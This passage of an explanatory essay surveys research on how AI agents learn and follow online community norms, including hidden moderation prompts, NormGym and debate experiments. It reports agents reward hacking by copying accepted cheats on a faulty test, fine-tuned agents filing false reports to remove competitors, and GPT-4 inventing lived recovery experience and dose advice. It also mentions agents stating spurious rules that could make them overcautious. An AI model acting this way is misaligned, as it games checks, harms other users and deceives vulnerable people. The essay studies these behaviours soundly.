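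The calculation may understate the temptation to hide automation, because people tend to respond more warmly to accounts they think are human. It also leaves out operators who would follow a rule whether or not they might get caught.

A community may still have good reason to exclude agents. People may want a forum where everyone is human, and an honest operator can respect that by staying away. But a ban that relies on agents to identify themselves will mostly remove the honest ones.

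Registered labels can give operators a reason to disclose their bots. Reddit's [App] label is part of a system that lets registered developers keep running their bots after the public API closes. An approved bot on Wikipedia can do its task openly, and other editors know whom to contact if it malfunctions. Registration also makes hiding a bot riskier if a platform can remove all of an operator's accounts when it finds a concealed one.

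Communities can accept agents on stated terms, such as a named operator, a limited task and a maximum number of posts a day. Andy says, from limited experience, that most Mastodon servers are willing to host openly labelled bots. Even written permission may not be enough, since moderators of r/climateskeptics banned several labelled bots that their rules allowed. An operator who sees that happen has less reason to label the next bot.

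### Rules that move into a prompt

Moderators increasingly use AI themselves, which creates a new place to hide rules. In an approach called policy-as-prompt, they write their policy as instructions to a general-purpose language model, which applies it to each post. They can change the policy by editing a sentence, without training a new model. Reddit's Rules Hub works in a broadly similar way.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that when moderators give a model private instructions, the rules that decide cases can differ from the published ones. Suppose r/AskReddit published a rule against low-effort answers, and its moderators privately instructed a model to treat any Wikipedia citation as low effort. Members could read the rule but not the instruction that determined which answers were removed. Moderators might keep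 the instruction private for the usual reason that people could use it to get around the filter.

The moderators may not fully control the rules either. The model's developer has usually given it instructions that take priority over the moderators' rules, and the moderators may not be able to see those instructions. A new version of the model may also interpret the same rule differently, so enforcement could change even if nobody edits the rules. Neumann and colleagues expect some communities to reword their rules to suit the model, until the rules cover only what it can apply.

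Volunteer moderators get to know their community partly by reading borderline posts and arguing with one another about them. Neumann and colleagues also worry that if a model makes those decisions, the volunteers may lose touch with how members' norms are changing and become worse at revising the rules. They therefore think models should only assist people who make the decisions.

The loss of knowledge is a prediction, because the paper presents an argument and no experiment. Subreddits have long used AutoModerator filters that their written rules don't mention. Moderators who have time could stay informed by reading the Rules Hub log.

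Moderators could publish the parts of their instructions to a model that define acceptable behaviour and withhold only the hints for spotting spam. Article 17 would not require even this. A platform must state which term a post broke and disclose any use of automation, but it need not reveal the instructions it gave the model.

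## Experiments on whether agents can learn a hidden norm

To follow an unwritten norm, an agent needs what researchers call normative competence, the ability to work out from interaction which behaviours a group enforces and to adjust to them. Real communities are a poor place to measure this. Tom and MJ Rathbun were each sanctioned only a few times, their operators may have intervened, and their underlying models had probably been trained on a great deal of text about Wikipedia and open-source software.

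Two experiments from autumn 2026 avoid these problems by placing agents in small artificial communities that enforce invented norms. In both, current models learned the norms unreliably, but the results suggest different reasons.

### Why a group might enforce a pointless rule

The invented norms in these experiments are deliberately arbitrary, an idea from earlier theory. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) distinguishes important rules from "silly" ones. Other people directly benefit when someone follows an important rule, such as a speed limit, but nobody directly benefits from compliance with a silly rule, such as a dress code. The group may still care deeply about a silly rule and punish anyone who breaks it.

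The main example is the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows, using only dark feathers and keeping the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used 9, since they shot most of their game with a shotgun. A robot that learned only what makes an arrow fly would skip the smoke and might pick bright feathers. When one Awá man used bright feathers on much longer arrows, the others mocked him.

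Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help members find out whether their group still enforces its rules at all. In their model, each interaction has a potential rule-breaker, a victim and a bystander. Some members always punish breaches when they are the bystander, and the rest never do. Nobody knows the share of punishers, and a member who thinks it is too low can leave. A member who has seen α punishers and β non-punishers, with initial expectations counted as if they were observations, estimates the chance that the next bystander will punish as

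p = α / (α + β)

Suppose a member starts as if they had seen one bystander punish and one not, then sees 8 of 10 bystanders punish. Their estimate of the share who punish is 9/12, or 75%, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. If the group adds three interactions about silly rules for every important one, the member sees 40 bystanders in the same period. If 32 of them punish, the estimate is 79% with a standard deviation of about 6 points, roughly half what it was without the silly rules.

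In simulations where silly rules placed little burden on members, groups with many of these rules were more likely to survive a false alarm that too few members would punish, and they broke up faster when there really were too few. When showing that they would punish placed a greater burden on members in each interaction, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed first.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) found another benefit in groups that had to learn enforcement from scratch. The agents learned by trial and error and did not use a language model. They collected berries worth 4 points each, but one type was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent collected one, the value of every further berry fell to 1 point. The delay made it hard for an agent to tell which berry had done the harm.

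A taboo on eating the poisonous berry helped the agents. An agent that broke the taboo was marked by a change of colour that the others could see but it could not. Any agent could fire a punishing beam, which took 20 points from the punisher and 35 from the target. If the target was marked, the punisher received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Punishing therefore gained points on average only if more than 57% of an agent's targets were marked, so agents had to learn to recognise offenders.

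When the researchers added a taboo on a harmless berry, agents learned faster and more stably to punish violations and to comply. The extra taboo probably gave them more offenders to practise punishing. The environment supplied both taboos, so the experiment shows how agents can learn to enforce rules but not how a group chooses them.

A newcomer may therefore face norms that have no purpose an outsider could guess. Arbitrary rules are also useful in experiments, because a model can't have learned an invented norm in training.

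### Learning from sanctions that everyone can see

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that learn what their group disapproves of by observing what it punishes. Whenever one agent has the chance to punish another, all the agents find out whether it did, and they record punishment as disapproval and no punishment as approval. Each agent trains a classifier on these records to predict what the group would punish, and the agent has a built-in motive to punish the same things.

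In two games where agents do badly if everyone acts selfishly, groups of these agents settled on shared norms and earned more. The norms often grew out of chance patterns early in training, so different runs could produce different norms.

Vinitsky and colleagues call public sanctioning their critical assumption, and Reddit violates it more clearly than any of their others. Other members can't learn from a shadowban or silent removal, because they see the posts that stay up but rarely the ones that were removed. A lack of punishment is also harder to interpret on a forum. In the experiment, an agent that could have punished but didn't was approving, whereas a moderator who does nothing may approve or may never have seen the post.

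### A debate with a hidden condition of entry

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) used silence as the sanction for breaking a norm. Their community is a debate in which language models answer difficult multiple-choice questions, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over three rounds. Two established members, both running on OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano model, know the norm and follow it. The newcomer, which runs on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, doesn't know it.

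If the newcomer's latest message follows the norm, the members share their reasoning. Otherwise, each replies only "No response." The newcomer has a reason to learn the norm because its answers improve when it can read the members' reasoning. It mostly watches at the start of a series of 50 questions and takes part more often as the series goes on.

A program can check whether a message follows each of the 48 norms. Some norms, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including a smiley, come from a test of how well models follow instructions. Others, such as starting with "gramblix" or writing "plok" instead of "therefore", use invented words.

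The simplest newcomer had only a memory of its last 10 debates. It almost never learned to follow the norm, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. A version that used Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, also mostly failed to follow norms.

Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", a separate step in which a model edits the newcomer's draft before it goes out. They tried four designs:

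- Direct Edit rewrites the draft to match the members' past conversations.
- Infer + Edit first describes the rule in a sentence or two, then edits the draft to fit the description.
- Theory of Mind keeps notes on what each member seems to believe and enforce.
- Contrastive compares the members' messages with newcomer messages that got no useful answer, and looks for the simplest rule that explains the difference.

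The modules helped a great deal, though unevenly. Direct Edit had the highest average norm-following rate, about 61%. Infer + Edit reached 63% with Gemma 4 31B, the largest of the three models used in the modules, but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B.

The evidence that agents need a special module is weaker than it looks, because the instructions also differed. The memory-only newcomer's instructions didn't mention a norm and told it only to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others wouldn't engage. The Infer + Edit instructions explained that some agents follow a criterion and give unhelpful responses to anyone who doesn't. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from telling the model that there was a rule to find, which an operator could do in one sentence.

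Some norms were also hard to carry out. Modules followed norms that required a small insertion, such as a symbol, about 61% of the time, but norms that required an exact count only 17% of the time. A model may miscount even after learning that it must use the word "true" exactly twice. Small differences in wording also affected compliance. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit followed the norm of opening with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but the equivalent norm for "zorbax" less than 2% of the time.

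### Copying the habits along with the norm

The next experiment tested for over-imitation, a possible weakness of the model trained on successful r/changemyview comments. Wynn and colleagues gave individual members harmless quirks. For example, the norm might require a smiley, while one member wrote in lower case and another often used exclamation marks. No member refused to answer a newcomer for lacking these quirks.

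The newcomers copied the quirks anyway. Combinations of model and module that followed the norm better also over-imitated more, and many combinations copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. In one case the norm was to include a lightning symbol, but the module's description of the rule also included a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

Direct Edit's share of this copying is unsurprising, because its instructions were to make the draft consistent with the patterns in the transcripts. The other modules are better evidence of over-imitation. Contrastive's instructions were to find the minimal rule and compare successes with failures, and Theory of Mind's also included looking for signs of enforcement. Both still over-imitated, though somewhat less than Infer + Edit.

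Copying everything is also a sensible strategy when messages can be any length, since adding a star does no harm and leaving out the real norm ends the conversation. Wynn and colleagues therefore made it harder to copy everything by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and giving members long-winded quirks, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet or laying out twelve numbered steps. They told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. An agent that knew which behaviour mattered would have kept the norm and dropped the quirks.

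Most combinations did much worse at both the questions and the norm. Both measures fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, which had been the strongest model. Preschool children do better on a comparable test. Earlier psychological research that Wynn and colleagues cite found that children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside.

The collapse is consistent with continued over-imitation, because it was worst for the combinations that had copied most before. This isn't direct proof, since long, cluttered examples may also have made the norm harder to find, even for a model that wasn't copying them.

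### NormGym: movement in a small community

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested norms about movement instead of writing. A newcomer enters a simple grid representing a place such as a café and has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Six to ten agents are present, and all except the newcomer follow fixed programs. Each agent's shirt colour shows which of three social groups it belongs to.

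The 50 norms fall into four families:

- Access norms restrict where agents may go, for example by requiring everyone to leave through the left door.
- Procedure norms restrict how or when they move, such as only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination norms give the shape of a queue.
- Allocation norms divide up shared resources, for instance by giving each social group its own exit.

An agent can physically break any of these norms. If it does, a red X appears on it for one step, visible to everyone, and it loses 20 points. Reaching a goal earns only 10, so taking a shortcut that breaks the norm always results in a net loss.

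The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step, it chooses a move and writes down what it currently thinks the norm is. At least one other agent doesn't know the norm, so there are usually breaches to learn from. After the last step, the newcomer keeps its final statement of the norm but can no longer revise it. It then faces three new situations in the same café and three in a different place. In each, the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm. A joint success requires reaching both goals without any breach.

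| Newcomer | Goals completed | Joint success, same place | Joint success, new place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 100% | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Four smaller models with downloadable weights had joint success rates between 0% and 3.3% in the familiar café.

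Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm removed more than four-fifths of its failures (shown in its two rows), so its main difficulty was learning the norm rather than obeying it. The models that learned a norm in the café could also mostly apply it elsewhere.

The ranking of the top two models is less meaningful because Claude Opus 5's whole lead over GPT-5.6 Sol came from queues. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 17 more of the 150 café tests overall. It succeeded 32 times on queues, compared with 10 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on allocation norms, with 16 successes to 10.

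The 88% human success rate counts only the best result for each norm, so it doesn't measure how well a typical person does. Li and colleagues recruited 50 people to show that the tasks were solvable and gave each of them two norms from a set of 25, or about four attempts per norm. If everyone succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of four people succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)⁴, which equals 88% when p is about 41%. If some norms are easier than others, the average success rate would have to be higher to produce the same result. The published figure is therefore consistent with typical people doing much better than the models or slightly worse than Claude Opus 5.

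### Which evidence the agents used

The models' statements of the norm improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the agents kept breaking the norm and being penalised. The statements improved most after an agent's own breaches, less after it saw another agent penalised, and hardly at all after it saw others behave acceptably.

In one NormGym run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another social group. Every breach in NormGym draws a red X, so a single unpunished move of this kind should have been enough to rule the idea out. Between steps 40 and 96, the model saw other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, but it dropped the idea only after it received a penalty itself that its rule did not explain.

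On a forum, one unpunished post would prove much less, but 173 would still be decisive. Even if moderators caught only one breach in ten, they would have about a one in 80 million chance of missing 173 independent breaches in a row.

Some of this bias towards first-hand experience may come from the experiment's design. The prompt described the newcomer's own penalties in words, while other agents' penalties appeared as marks in a picture. The newcomer's memory also covered only the last 10 steps, plus a few older ones with penalties, so most acceptable behaviour soon dropped out of it. But the short memory can't explain the 173 moves, because at that rate any 10 steps would have included about 30 of them.

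An agent that learns mainly from its own breaches would have trouble in a real community. NormGym never expels anyone, but a subreddit's moderators might ban an account after two or three bad posts. The human participants more often said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

The models also stated rules that did not exist. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to break each final statement into separate rules and compare them with the real norm. Of the rules that Claude Opus 5 stated, 43% were spurious and another 29% repeated the task's instructions. In one case it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added an exit route and several no-go areas. Extra rules don't necessarily make an agent break the norm, but they could make it too cautious, so that on a forum it might avoid links or jokes that nobody minds.

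Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Its joint success rose from 0% to 13.7% (7 of 51 tests, three per norm) when the training combined choosing acceptable moves with judging other agents' moves. The trained model still barely revised its statements after watching others. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

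### Do agents copy too much or too little?

NormGym also tested imitation, and its result seems to contradict that of the debate experiment. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect record and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect record on six of the eight and never named the habit as the norm. It did worse on the two norms that forbade a particular door, and on one of them it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way.

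The disagreement is partly explained by what the two tests measured. Wynn and colleagues counted every copied quirk, while Li and colleagues checked whether the agent reached its goals without a breach, which an agent can do even if it pauses needlessly. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore have copied some habits without lowering its score. Li and colleagues also tested only norms that the model had already mastered, so their results provide little evidence about what happens when a model is still unsure.

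A third study, of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, found copying on a much larger scale. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass all the tests. Vaid instructed them not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task.

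Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' code. Of the agents that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid offers two explanations. The "accepted" label may act as permission, or the teammate's code may simply show how to pass. When a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, the rate at which agents copied it fell from 96% to 68%, which supports the first explanation. The remaining 68% supports the second, because a reversed cheat gives no permission but still shows a method that works on the faulty test.

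| | Wynn and colleagues | Li and colleagues, test with an added habit | Vaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that could copy | GPT-5 Nano, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.6 Sol | Six commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and two open ones |
| Did the agent know the rule? | No | No | Yes |
| What there was to copy | Individual members' quirks | A habit that all the others shared | A teammate's cheat |
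| Benefit of copying | None beyond the norm itself | None | Passing the faulty test |

Model size doesn't explain these results on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted an irrelevant habit in NormGym, yet in Vaid's experiments every OpenAI model cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. In the debate experiment, the largest model was the best at following norms, and models that followed norms better also copied more quirks. Size may still matter across a wider range, since nobody has run the debate experiment's over-imitation test with a model as strong as GPT-5.6 Sol.

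Incentives explain the cheating better. A teammate's cheat was useful to an agent trying to pass, whereas pausing after every move in a café gains nothing. But incentives can't easily explain why the newcomers in the debate did so badly when copying became expensive. The task probably matters there, because a model editing text to resemble other text has to work out which resemblances count, while a model planning a route has a goal to guide it.

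Differences in training also matter. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and when it could see that a cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But another 2026 study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so these results don't establish a ranking of companies.

The cheating results suggest that writing down an online community's norm may not be enough to make agents follow it if they can see posts that break it, such as those moderators have missed. Vaid's agents had the rule in their instructions but mostly followed their teammates' example. A quick warning from an honest teammate helped. When the record carried no label, 20% of agents cheated after a warning in the team chat, but 82% did so if the system had already accepted the cheat.

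### Matching behaviour doesn't prove that an agent has learned a norm

All these experiments have to use an agent's behavior to infer what it has learned. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) argue that this is risky because agents can behave the same way whether they are imitating one another, each pursuing their own advantage or acting on a shared expectation. A community would notice the difference only when circumstances changed, for example when the member that everyone was imitating left.

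The researchers tested this with groups of four agents. Each agent received 10 points per round and could put some into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so an agent got back only 0.4 points for each point it contributed, but the group gained 0.6. In some conditions, they also asked each agent privately what members typically contributed and what they ought to contribute.

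Just asking agents about norms raised their contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 points, depending on the model. Agents also agreed more closely on what members typically did than on what members should do. The models were small and fairly old, but the first result may also apply to NormGym, where the newcomer had to state the norm at every step. An agent that isn't asked about norms might score lower there.

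### When following a norm does harm

An advantage of the invented norms is that an agent is always right to follow them. Real norms make assumptions about the people who follow them that may not hold for an AI agent.

In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) studied this in five subreddits for people recovering from opioid use. They gathered norms from the subreddits' written rules, from comments that members had upvoted or downvoted, and from 61 research articles. They then had GPT-4 write replies to posts from 2018 to 2021, without publishing the replies, and had a second model judge whether they followed each norm.

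| Norm | Source | Replies that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't promote products or clinics | Written rule | 98.8% |
| Respect anonymity | Written rule and research | 94.4% |
| Use the community's own vocabulary | Votes and research | 80.4% |
| Don't prescribe doses or treatment | Written rule and votes | 65.0% |
| Share lived experience | Votes and research | 30.0% |
| Cite sources for factual advice | Votes and research | 5.1% |

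Whether a community had written a norm down did not reliably predict whether GPT-4 followed it. GPT-4 kept to written rules against advertising but often broke the written rule against prescribing treatment. Leaving out advertising is easy, but avoiding prescribing treatment requires judging where encouragement ends and medical advice begins. Mittal and colleagues did not score human replies in the same way, so the rates don't show whether community members do any better.

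The most troubling replies followed a norm. Members value advice from people who have been through recovery themselves, and GPT-4 made up that experience. One reply began "I have been through the process of quitting subs myself", where "subs" means the medication Suboxone. Another recommended a lower dose, citing an invented experience with a higher one. The accounts on r/changemyview also had invented lives, but the worst likely outcome there was a changed opinion, while these replies might lead someone to change their medication.

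GPT-4 also picked up words such as "addicts" and "clean", which members may use about themselves but clinical experts consider stigmatising. A newcomer that learns only how members talk would miss that the acceptability of a word also depends on who says it.

GPT-4 was an old model by 2026, and it had no chance to learn from members' reactions. A newer model might give safer advice, but it would still have no recovery of its own to describe. It could follow the norm of sharing lived experience only by lying, so it should leave that to people.

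### Sanctions that serve the agent who reports

Learning from sanctions also depends on members punishing real breaches. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what happens when agents can gain by reporting one another. In one of their three simulations, 16 to 64 marketing agents competed for votes from simulated social media users. Their instructions listed the norms, such as not making deceptive claims about products, and any report permanently removed the accused agent.

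Half of the agents were badly behaved. In one version, the researchers created them by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and insecure code, which have nothing to do with marketing or reporting. These agents broke the norms more often than the others. They also filed many more false reports against competitors, and some wrote in their reasoning that their aim was to get rid of those competitors. In the marketing simulation, the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

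Whether the agents made false reports seems to have depended on who stood to gain. In a simulation of a shared fishery, where one agent's overfishing hurts all the others, the same fine-tuned agents mostly reported real offenders.

A better system scored each agent's reliability over time and punished repeated false reports increasingly heavily. Its best version wrongly removed about half as many good agents as the simple system, while removing bad ones equally well. Slashdot's reviews of members' ratings were a similar safeguard.

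False reports can mislead an agent that is trying to learn a norm. If competitors use them to get honest posts removed, a newcomer who watches the removals could conclude that the community forbids something it welcomes. Reddit's plan to consider accusations that an account is a bot carries a similar risk.

### How much harder a real forum is

Li and colleagues acknowledge that NormGym simplifies social life. Its norms never change, its other agents follow scripts, and everyone sees each sanction immediately. The debate experiment is closer to a forum because its sanction is a refusal to engage, but the newcomer still gets a clear signal, since breaking the norm always draws a refusal and following it always gets an answer.

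On a forum, acceptable and unacceptable posts alike often get no reply, so an agent learns much less about the rule from each silence. A subreddit also has many norms at once, and its moderators may disagree. Models that struggle to learn one fixed norm from perfect feedback are unlikely to do well in these conditions unaided. Reading a community's written rules and past discussions could help them, and so could the fact that real norms are usually less arbitrary than a ban on moving on odd-numbered turns.

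The scores also apply only to the models tested, and newer models may learn norms better. Vaid's experiments already used Claude Opus 5.5, a successor to the model that led in NormGym, and other companies have released newer models too. The strongest models in NormGym did far better than the small ones, so considerable improvement from one generation to the next would not be surprising.

Better norm learning would have its own risks. Wynn and colleagues warn that models that easily adopt a group's unspoken conventions could "lower barriers to deceptive conformity, manipulation, or unauthorized social engineering" in online groups. An agent that knows what annoys a community can use that knowledge to avoid causing trouble, or to pass for a member, as the accounts on r/changemyview did with much cruder methods. Neither benchmark distinguishes these uses, because a newcomer scores the same whether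 or not it would tell the others that it is an AI.

Wynn and colleagues ask for transparency and human oversight to develop alongside the research. They also plan to publish their code and all 48 norms. The norms would be of little use to a covert operator, since real forums don't have rules such as beginning with "gramblix". The modules could be more useful if somebody adapted them to real communities, although at present they would copy many of the wrong things.
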